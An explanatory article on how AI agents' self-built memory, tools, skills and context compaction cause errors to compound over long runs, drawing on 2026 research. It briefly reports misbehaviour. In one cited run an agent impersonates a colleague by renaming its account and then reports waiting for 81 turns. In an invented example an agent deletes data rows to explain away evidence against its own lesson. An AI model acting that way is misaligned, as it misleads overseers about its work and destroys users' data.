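# Why the tools and memories that AI agents build for themselves often fail over long runs

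## What does it mean for an AI agent to build its own tools and memory?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and calling other software. Many agents also write tools and notes for their own later use. A coding agent may keep a progress log, save a script it expects to need again, or record which of a project's tests tend to fail even when the code is correct. Such an agent is self-scaffolded, meaning that it writes and maintains some of the tools, notes or skills it works with, while the weights of its language model (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. These aids can help an agent complete much longer jobs than the model could otherwise manage, but they can also preserve its mistakes, and over a long run the harm from those mistakes sometimes outweighs the help.

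### The agent loop

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces its final message.

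In this design, the prompt holds all the information the model has about the job so far, and it gets longer at every step. The model's context window limits this growth. The window is the largest amount of text the model can handle in one query, including its own output.

Nor does the model learn from the job in the way it learned during training. Retraining after every session would cost far too much, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, point out, and fine-tuning on a few recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities. What can change cheaply is the harness: the prompt, the stored notes, the skills, the control code. They write this as

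$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t, \mathcal{H}_t)$$

where *c* is the harness, *H* is the experience collected up to step *t*, and *f* is whatever procedure turns experience into edits. The weights are the same before and after.

If nothing edits the harness, each new session starts with what *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, calls "partial amnesia". A bigger context window does not fix this, because it lets a model read more text at once but does not carry information from one session to the next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task takes, how much text a model can read at once, and whether information from one session is still available in the next.

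### Four kinds of self-built aid

The simplest aid is a running summary. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it, replacing the long history with a shorter stand-in from which the agent continues. In an early version, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary in ordinary text. The newer version runs automatically, and its output includes an encrypted item intended to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation. The summary is already in the context, so the model reads it at every step without having to look for it. However, the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out, unless it also saved that detail somewhere else.

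A memory store sits outside the context window, so it outlasts both compaction and the end of a session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a store made up of a folder of files that the company's model Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete. A standing instruction tells the model to look in the folder before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. Other systems convert each record into a list of numbers and fetch the records whose numbers are closest to those of the current task. This method scales to millions of records, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) notes that it finds the most similar records and cannot identify what caused what.

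An agent can store two kinds of memory. Episodic memory consists of trajectories, the full records of what the agent did and observed on each task. Consolidated memory consists of lessons, rules or summaries that a model has distilled from trajectories. In Du's example, the record that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February is episodic, and "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is the consolidated version. The consolidated version is shorter and applies to future documents, but it is a guess, since the user may have wanted that format for only one British client. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a trajectory often comes with a single label, success or failure, which doesn't show which of the many actions produced the outcome. Any method for extracting lessons therefore has to guess which actions mattered and under what conditions.

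The agent must also choose what to write down before it knows what it will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in designing memory. One response is to revise the notes later. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory store. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads up to 100 sessions and builds a new store, leaving the old one intact.

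Agents also write code for themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the practice into creating a tool for some need, selecting one from the existing collection, refining it after feedback, and reusing it on new tasks. The tool may be a single function or a wrapper around an outside service. It is usually stored as a file, which the agent finds by name or description and then runs. A model can at least compare a note it reads with whatever else is in the context, but when it runs a script it normally sees only the output, so a mistake in the script reaches it as data.

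The most elaborate aid is a skill library. A skill is a stored procedure, written as instructions, code or both, that an agent loads when a task needs it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts, *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*): a condition *C* for when the skill applies, the procedure *π*, a test *T* for when it has finished, and an interface *R* through which the agent or another skill can call it. A skill can chain many tool calls together and, unlike a plan, is kept after the job ends. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves routines that have worked, gives each a plain-language description, and combines old routines for new tasks. Because the agent relies on *C* to choose a skill, a good procedure with a badly defined condition can still do damage.

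### The feedback loop

Du describes an agent with memory in two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first, the model *π*, with weights *θ*, picks an action *a* based on the latest input *x*, the goal *g*, and what the reading operation *R* retrieves from the memory *M*. In the second, the operation *U* builds the next memory from the old memory, the input, the action just taken, the environment's response *o* and any score *r*. Each action therefore depends on memory and also affects what is stored next. Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

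The loop also links skills and memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* observes that running a skill leaves a trace, the trace becomes memory, and the memory influences which skill the agent picks next. This can help the agent, because a correct lesson saves steps and a cleaner run gives better material for the next lesson. But in the two equations, only what arrives through *o* and *r* can favour true memories over false ones. External feedback, meaning information about success that does not come from the model's own judgment, can counteract an error. When there is little of it, an error can persist through many cycles of the loop.

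### An invented example: the date parser

In this invented example, a company gives an agent a week to merge its branches' order records and report sales by month. The agent writes a date parser that reads 04/03/2026 with the month first, as Americans do, and switches to day first only when the month-first reading is impossible, as with 25/03/2026. The American branch's file, on which the parser is always right, comes first, followed by the British file.

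| Day | What the agent does | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Writes the parser and tries it on ten American rows; all ten come out right | A test on day-first dates whose true values the agent knows |
| Monday evening | Saves the lesson "the parser is reliable" | Saving the evidence with the lesson: ten rows, one file, month first |
| Tuesday | Continues from a compacted history that includes "dates parsed and checked" | A link from the summary to Monday's test |
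| Wednesday | Runs the parser on the British file, which produces no error message | Comparing some parsed rows with the originals; treating the switch to day first as a warning |
| Thursday | Notices orders with a shipping date before the order date, consults the lesson, blames the branch's data, and writes a filter that deletes those rows | Opening the deleted rows, or Monday's trajectory |
| Friday | Saves parser and filter together as a skill and applies it to four more branches | Reconciling monthly totals with the branches' own accounts |

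The parser misreads every British date whose day is 12 or lower, except those like 2 February, where the day and month are the same number. This affects 132 of the year's 365 dates, or 36%. On half of them, the order date moves later by roughly a month or more. If shipping dates are correct and orders ship within days, those orders now appear to have shipped before the customer placed them, and Thursday's filter deletes them. On the other 66 dates, the order date moves earlier, which looks like slow delivery. The filter keeps those rows, but it has deleted the best clue that their dates are wrong too.

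On Thursday, the agent had evidence against its lesson but used the lesson to explain the evidence away. Real agents do something similar. In *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems on the histories of real software projects, agents tended to follow a memory as a solution instead of reassessing it against the current task. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, recounts a case from Anthropic's own trials in which Claude, playing a Pokémon game, had noted a building's position wrongly and kept falling into the same trap on the map. It got through only after the dreaming process compared the note with the original log and corrected it.

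The checks in the table are not equally strong. Anthropic's documentation advises marking work complete only after an end-to-end test. Friday's reconciliation is such a test, and it would expose a wrong date whatever the cause. A second model acting as grader is a weaker check. The Decoder reports that on Anthropic's platform the grader works in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning cannot influence it, but it checks the output against criteria that a developer has written. If those criteria require only that every row have a valid date, all 132 wrong dates would pass.

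### The no-memory baseline

If an agent becomes more able as it works, a test at the start may understate what it can do later. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps of abstract grid puzzles. Running on the model GLM 5.2, the agent scored 22% without memory, peaked at 44%, and was back at 22% by step 400. An initial test would have shown only half of the peak score, while a forecast based on the climb alone would have been far too high. On GPT-5.5, the agent began at 78%, gained two points and then lost twelve. Tests for dangerous capabilities may also understate what an agent can do later if it starts them with an empty memory, though whatever causes the later decline also limits how far the agent can improve on its first result.

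The starting figures in that experiment are no-memory baselines, which measure how the same agent performs on the same tasks without stored memory. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the baseline agent has nothing added to its prompt or files. The matching baseline for a self-written tool or skill is the agent's performance without that tool or skill.

Memory can help an agent solve some tasks and cause it to fail others, which a difference in average scores doesn't show. Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it fails with memory. For example, a hypothetical agent solves 70 of 100 tasks without memory. With memory, it solves 12 of the 30 it used to fail, a gain of 40%, and fails 7 of the 70 it used to solve, a regression of 10%. Its average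 score rises by five points.

Even that regression might not be caused by memory, because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. When Lee and colleagues ran their agent again without memory, it failed on average 9.7% of the tasks that it had solved in most of its earlier runs. A regression of 10% is hardly distinguishable from that. *MemDev-Bench* uses a stricter test for memory-induced degradation, which means failing a task with memory that the agent solves without it. It considers only the 76 tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory, and attributes a failure to memory only where memory visibly shaped the decision or edit that failed. Manual inspection still found 115 such failures across five memory systems.

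## How do small errors add up over a long run?

An agent that stores nothing can still fail on a long job, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. How quickly the risk of failure grows depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and at least as much on what happens after them.

### The simplest model

Suppose that all *N* steps of a job must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability *p*, whatever came before. The agent then finishes the job with probability $p^N$. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *N* gives the horizon length, the longest job that the agent can finish at that rate:

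$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and one with *p* = 0.999 has an even chance of completing about 693. When errors are rare, dividing the error rate by ten multiplies the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate by ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is, since a gain of less than one percentage point per step can let an agent complete much longer tasks. If the agent with *p* = 0.99 has to succeed nine times out of ten instead of half the time, it manages only about 10 steps.

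The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that no error can be undone. The claim that compounding errors doom language models relies on this formula, so it matters how far real agents depart from it.

To drop the first assumption, replace the fixed error rate with a hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given step, provided it has not failed before. Writing $\lambda_t$ for the hazard at step *t*, the chance of getting through *N* steps is

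$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

The hazard is the chance that the agent fails at a step after succeeding at all the earlier ones. If it is 1 − *p* at every step, the chance of completing all *N* steps is again $p^N$. A rising hazard means that the agent becomes less reliable as the run goes on, while a falling one means that it is most likely to fail near the start.

### A model with recovery

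Without the second assumption, we need a model with three states, in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. Every run starts clean. At each step, a clean run has probability *q* of picking up an error and becoming contaminated, which means it continues with a wrong belief, number or file. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r* per step, fails permanently with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. In the earlier example, the date parser contaminated the run on Monday, and the agent noticed nothing odd until Thursday.

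The mean length of a run in this model is

$$\frac{r+b}{bq} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The two terms have a simple meaning. Each contamination ends in failure with probability *b*/(*r* + *b*), so the run goes through (*r* + *b*)/*b* contaminations on average, the last of them fatal. Each takes 1/*q* clean steps to arrive, which gives the first term. The second term is the total time that the run spends contaminated. With *q* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the model gives these figures:

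| Recovery probability *r* | Mean number of contaminations | Mean run length | Chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 110 steps | 41% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 210 steps | 63% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 510 steps | 82% |

An agent that never recovered from errors would have to make them a fifth as often to last 510 steps. The hazard in this model starts at zero, because a clean run cannot fail in a single step, and then climbs to a steady level. We should therefore expect some early rise in the hazard even from an agent that makes errors at a constant rate.

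*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the same form but calculates the chance of surviving a fixed number of steps instead of the mean run length. With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, increasing *r* from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. By the formula above, the mean run length rises from 53 steps to 220. The paper also calculates the chance that a run has survived to step 100 and carries no error, which the mean run length doesn't show. Without recovery, this chance is only about 0.05, so roughly half of the surviving runs are carrying an error. Neither set of parameters was measured in real agents, and both models keep *q*, *r* and *b* constant, although they may vary in real agents.

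A single error can contaminate the rest of a run, as in a recorded run that Wang, Wen and colleagues use as their example. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. Nothing in the run made it check its false belief that it had asked Turner, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

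### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used a simple addition task to test whether errors make further errors more likely. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. The experimenters supply the plan (which word to look up) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so any failure is one of execution.

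Sinha and colleagues first tested open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts. Under $p^N$, a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the measured accuracy fell from turn to turn. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so the fall reflects new errors and not just one early error carried forward.

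As a run gets longer, the context grows and the model's own errors pile up in it. To separate the effects of length and errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the context if the whole history is correct, while a difference in accuracy between equally long histories with different numbers of errors must come from the errors. They found both effects. The tendency of a model to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors is called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suspect that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may well be another error.

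Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Planted errors did not have this effect on thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Training on rewards for correct results may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, because the history did not include their earlier reasoning. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. This fits the second explanation, but the experiment did not separate the two.

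Asking models to check their own work helped little. Gemma3 models that rechecked their total at each turn did better at first, but then they ran out of context sooner and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Letting the model see only its most recent turns worked much better, but this task makes that easy because the latest total is all the model needs from the past.

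The study's 2025 scores are now out of date. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could manage 432, and DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could not get beyond six. The design is still useful because the experimenters set the number of errors themselves, so a harder stretch of the task cannot explain why accuracy fell. But the design can't show how much self-conditioning matters in real work, where an agent chooses its own actions and can often undo them. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. That is weaker evidence, since an agent may repeat a useless action because it has no better idea.

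### Wrong drafts and thinking models

Errors in a model's context can lower its accuracy even when it reasons before answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. Most of the open models lost around 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics, and some small ones lost far more. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on problems from a 2024 contest. The strongest models lost little. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 stayed at 88% on the 2024 problems and fell from 88% to 82% on a 2025 set. Under the same condition, Gemini 3 Pro's score was unchanged on the 2024 problems and fell four points on the 2025 set.

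Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions exactly. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions closer to it than those they wrote from scratch.

This result is compatible with the one for thinking models in the running-sum task. In that task, the old errors belong to earlier turns and the model can work out the new total without consulting them, whereas a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve. An agent that spends fifty steps on the same failing program is probably closer to the wrong-draft case. However, this experiment used drafts from other models and tested single problems, so it does not measure how quickly a long run deteriorates.

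### Does the hazard rise during a run?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But the average may include steps that come after a first error, in which case it can fall even if the hazard is constant. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of making its first error at each step, and every later step is also wrong. Over 30 steps, its accuracy falls from about 0.90 in the first ten to about 0.60 in the last ten.

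Another result in the same study is harder to reconcile with a constant hazard. On the most agent-like task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. Under $p^N$, it should then succeed in about 76% of runs with 16 links, but it succeeded in 13%. Mittal reports that a curve of the $p^N$ type fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but compared it only with a straight line and a sudden threshold. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the scores.

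Newer models also show sudden drops in success as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robotics tasks, which they lengthened by adding subtasks. Success held steady or declined gently at first, then collapsed. The collapse came after very few added subtasks in web tasks, and later in database tasks. This does not prove that the risk of failure at each step rises during a run, because longer tasks can also be harder, with more subtasks to plan and coordinate.

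Comparisons between tasks can also mislead in the other direction, by making an agent's risk of failure seem to fall during a run when it is constant. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, or chance of failing, for each minute a human would need to do the task, and therefore a half-life. Ord withdrew this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the hazard falls during a task. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether this happens, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per step and the other half a constant 10%, the average hazard falls from 5.5% at the first step to 2.2% at step 21, even though the hazard on each task stays the same,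 because most runs on the hard tasks have failed by then.

Running the same task many times removes this problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an analysis that did this on Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool use. With the model and task held fixed, a tool call that strayed from the standard path was associated with a 22.7-point increase in straying at the next call. This suggests that errors lead to more errors, though a stray call is not always a mistake.

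Sinha and colleagues and Mittal also got opposite results when they shortened the context. Showing the model only recent turns helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, but in Mittal's tasks a shortened context made success fall faster as runs got longer. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But shortening the context also removed much of the agent's earlier working, so the comparison changed both what the model could read and how much. Compaction has the same problem, because it can remove needed facts along with old errors.

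### What happens after the first mistake

The recovery probability *r* is hard to measure because someone has to decide where each run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had human annotators do this for 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and bioinformatics. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

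Errors came in clusters. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If errors were independent, the two rates in each field would be equal. Software agents followed about 60% of their errors with a correct step, but they had not necessarily recovered, because a step can be sensible in itself and still build on a false result. Rahman and colleagues therefore count a run as recovered only if it solves the task. In 84.1% of failed runs in these two fields, the final step looked correct.

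Errors can also cluster because a stretch of work is difficult, even if none of them causes the next. Sinha and colleagues could rule this out by planting the errors, but Rahman and colleagues only observed what happened. Their runs, however, come from realistic tasks and many models, while Sinha and colleagues planted errors in one artificial exercise.

Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, while computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to external feedback, since in software a failing test exposes an error and a passing test confirms the repair. The fields also differ in other ways, including task difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the value of feedback. It does show that noticing a mistake and repairing it are separate abilities. The overall recovery rate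 of 30.5% also depends on the mix of tasks, because nearly three quarters of the runs were terminal tasks.

A second model can help, but even strong models have difficulty finding the first mistake in a run. The best of six large models located it in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the annotated runs, did better. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on a terminal benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among attempts does not repair a failed run, so this method suits tasks that an agent can safely attempt several times.

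Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of their two collections of runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of all the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, much as the agent with the date parser deleted suspicious rows but kept trusting the parser.

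These percentages are not recovery rates, because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run that had removed its error would have been more likely to succeed and so be excluded. The study's annotator judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough for it to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

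### Which ability fails first

A single success rate can also hide differences between the abilities a task requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, on a ledger of 400 records presented one at a time. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two integers, recognise whether the code had appeared before, and increase a counter by one.

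Over 20 runs, the hazard of an error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first 200 steps to 0.011 afterwards. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for copying and adding did not clearly rise. Part of the increase for repeated codes comes from the experiment's design, because a code can return after a gap of 150 or 300 steps only late in a run. At gaps of 5 and 40 steps, the model missed no more repeats late in the run than early on. But it reported new codes as old ones once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second.

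The counter had been perfect, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The effect on copying and adding was much smaller. In another experiment, Serval edited one of the model's earlier answers to add ten to the counter. The model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs, so its recovery probability was close to zero. When Serval put a reminder of the true value before every later record, the model returned to the correct count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

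A single reminder was less dependable. In 15 runs, irrelevant text broke the counter and one reminder followed. The counter was then right for at least five steps in eight of those runs, but it later failed again in four of the eight. With a reminder before every record, the counter never failed, while neutral text of the same length did not prevent errors.

Serval's interventions, like the planted histories in the running-sum task, identify causes and not just associations. But the interventions cover one small model, run without thinking, on one artificial task. A counter that goes up by one is also easier to maintain than a running sum. The reminder came from a program that always had the correct count, whereas an agent that took the reminder from its own notes would repeat any error in them.

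## Why do agents lose track of their work in very long runs?

An agent can lose track of its work for three reasons. The model may make poor use of a long context that contains everything it needs, a problem engineers call context rot. Compaction may remove or distort something the agent needs. Or the agent may misread its situation and keep acting on the false belief, even when the correct facts are available. These causes can combine, since a distorted summary can create a false belief, but they need different remedies. For example, a bigger context window doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood an email.

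### Context rot

Context rot can occur even when the whole context is correct, whereas self-conditioning depends on the model's own errors. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research that reported accuracy drops of between 13.9% and 85% as the context grew. Those figures are a poor guide to the newest models. The more recent evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which the same model works with either its full history or a compacted one.

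Lengths in these experiments are given in tokens, the words or pieces of words in which models process text. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, on web research and programming. With a 128,000-token window and no compaction, the model solved 49.2% of the research questions and 49.8% of the programming tasks. With a 32,000-token window and compaction, it solved 40.7% and 45.8%. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference for a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. It solved 59.5% of programming tasks with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, and 59.8% with an 80,000-token window and compaction.

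The shorter contexts did not win these comparisons, but compaction does damage of its own, so the results show only that context rot did no more harm at these lengths than compaction did. Developers still treat long contexts as a problem. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some jobs and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones, although current windows hold up to a million. Shorter contexts are also cheaper and faster, so this advice doesn't show how severe context rot is either.

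### How compaction works

Compaction begins when the context exceeds a set budget. In the notation of Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, the context then has four parts: the fixed prompt *P*, which contains the user's task; the previous summary $M_{t-1}$; the history $H_t$ that has built up since that summary; and the latest exchange $R_t$. A compressor, usually the same model as the agent, reads them and writes a new summary:

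$$M_t = \mathcal{C}(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t)$$

The harness deletes $M_{t-1}$ and $H_t$, and the agent continues from *P*, $M_t$ and $R_t$. The new summary, $M_t$, is the only record of $H_t$ in the context, and the compressor will build the next summary from it. A fact from the start of the run therefore stays in the context only if every later summary keeps it. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping the fact, the chance that it would remain after five summaries would be 59%.

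Longer histories also lose a larger share of their content when models summarise them. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise histories of different lengths. The summaries averaged 981 tokens for histories of about 2,000 tokens, or 48% of the original length, but only 3,015 tokens for histories of 98,304 tokens, or 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made almost no difference. Cim and colleagues suspect that the models learned a habitual length from the short summaries in their training data. Long histories contain a lot of repetition, so the drop in length doesn't measure how much information is lost, but a model that writes three times as much about 48 times as much text has to leave more out.

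Compaction also leaves out different things each time. When Cim and colleagues repeated the same compaction ten times with gpt-oss-120B, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% of the mean for a history of 4,000 tokens and 69% for one of 96,000. The summaries of the longer history were also less similar in meaning. Two agents that had done identical work could therefore continue with different facts. The four models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may produce more consistent summaries.

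Chen and colleagues describe an agent that was looking for a first name shared by two people and had the candidates Tom, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as still to be checked, so the agent never finished checking Tom, the correct answer. In another run, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in a second. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. About 90% of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues found were omissions, like the loss of Tom. Instructions, including those about safety, can disappear as easily as facts. Nothing alerts the agent, because its later steps are consistent with the faulty summary.

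### Summaries compared with dropping old text

Losing facts seems to be only part of the problem, because summarising the early part of a run can work no better than dropping it entirely. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 147 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated everyday apps by sending them commands. The model MiniMax-M3 was both agent and compressor. With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, dropping the oldest text did as well as summarising or slightly better. Summarising did better only at the tightest budget, below 4,000 tokens, by 72.8% to 42.2%. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

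Forgetting is less harmful in AppWorld because an agent can ask an app again for anything it has lost. The result at 16,000 tokens also means little. Min and Chen found that the same model's full histories on another set of AppWorld tasks peaked at about 14,000 tokens on average, so a budget of 16,000 would often have triggered no compaction. The tie at 4,000 tokens did not hold everywhere either. On 168 separate test tasks with about the same budget, Min and colleagues found that summaries beat dropping text by 71.4% to 63.7%. Dropping text was slightly better on the easy tasks but far worse on the hard ones, where it succeeded in 33.3% of runs, compared with 60.3% for summaries. The comparison therefore depends on how much early information a task needs.

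Surprisingly, summaries were not clearly better at every budget, so Min and colleagues ran three further tests to find out why. The first examined whether agents stop when they should. For each run that included a compaction, they took the agent's last decision, held the task and the state of the apps fixed, and sampled ten next actions under each version of the history. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it read a summary, 66.6% when it read the full history, and 77.2% when it read only the most recent text. With a summary, it more often kept working or supplied an answer that the task did not call for. A higher stopping rate is not always better, since an agent can stop too early, but here the summary seems to have made it harder for the agent to tell how much of the work was done.

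Another test measured how strongly recent steps influence what the agent does next. Min and colleagues compared the agent's choices under different contexts with its choices under the full history. They used total variation distance, which is 0 when the choices have the same probabilities and 1 when they have no overlap. The distance was 0.149 when the agent had the previous summary and the recent steps word for word, 0.233 when the compressor had merged those steps into a new summary, and 0.289 when the steps were missing. By this measure, summarising the recent steps preserved only about 40% of their effect on the agent's next action.

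Finally, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their state at each of 590 compactions and let the agent take up to five actions, with either the new summary or the text it had replaced. The summary led to about 11 more errors per 100 first actions. Repeats of earlier commands rose by only about 3 per 100 at the first action, but by more at the second. This pattern fits an agent that loses track of its work, runs into an error and then redoes old work to find out where it is.

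The two versions of each test start from the same state, so the summary must have caused the difference. The tests do not show whether the summaries omitted recent progress, misdescribed it, or described it in a form the model failed to use. They also cover only one model on one benchmark, with budgets far smaller than most agents have.

### Plans that look like facts

Summaries can also mislead by containing too much. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 instruct the compressor to include decisions or next steps. The compressor therefore writes plans as well as records, and the agent cannot later tell them apart. In one AppWorld task, the user wanted to send a friend a list of films "as per their request". The compressor recorded sending the list as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend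 had not asked for.

Min and Chen analysed 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote during AppWorld tasks. They counted an entry as supported if its content came from an app's output or the previous summary. Exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, were unsupported in 3.4% of cases, compared with 67.7% of to-do items and 86.1% of entries listing what the user still wanted. These shares are upper limits, because the model that judged the entries tended to label them unsupported. Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but Luna added new ones each time, so each summary contained about four.

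In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a particular entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any output, and another three contradicted an output. Language models traced the failures to these entries, though two rounds of tracing agreed on every run.

Min and Chen blame mostly additions, while Chen and colleagues blame mostly omissions. The tasks probably explain the difference. An AppWorld agent can look up a forgotten fact, and the user's request stays in its prompt, so a wrong instruction does more harm than a missing detail. But a web-research agent that has lost a candidate has no reason to look for it again.

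### Better summaries

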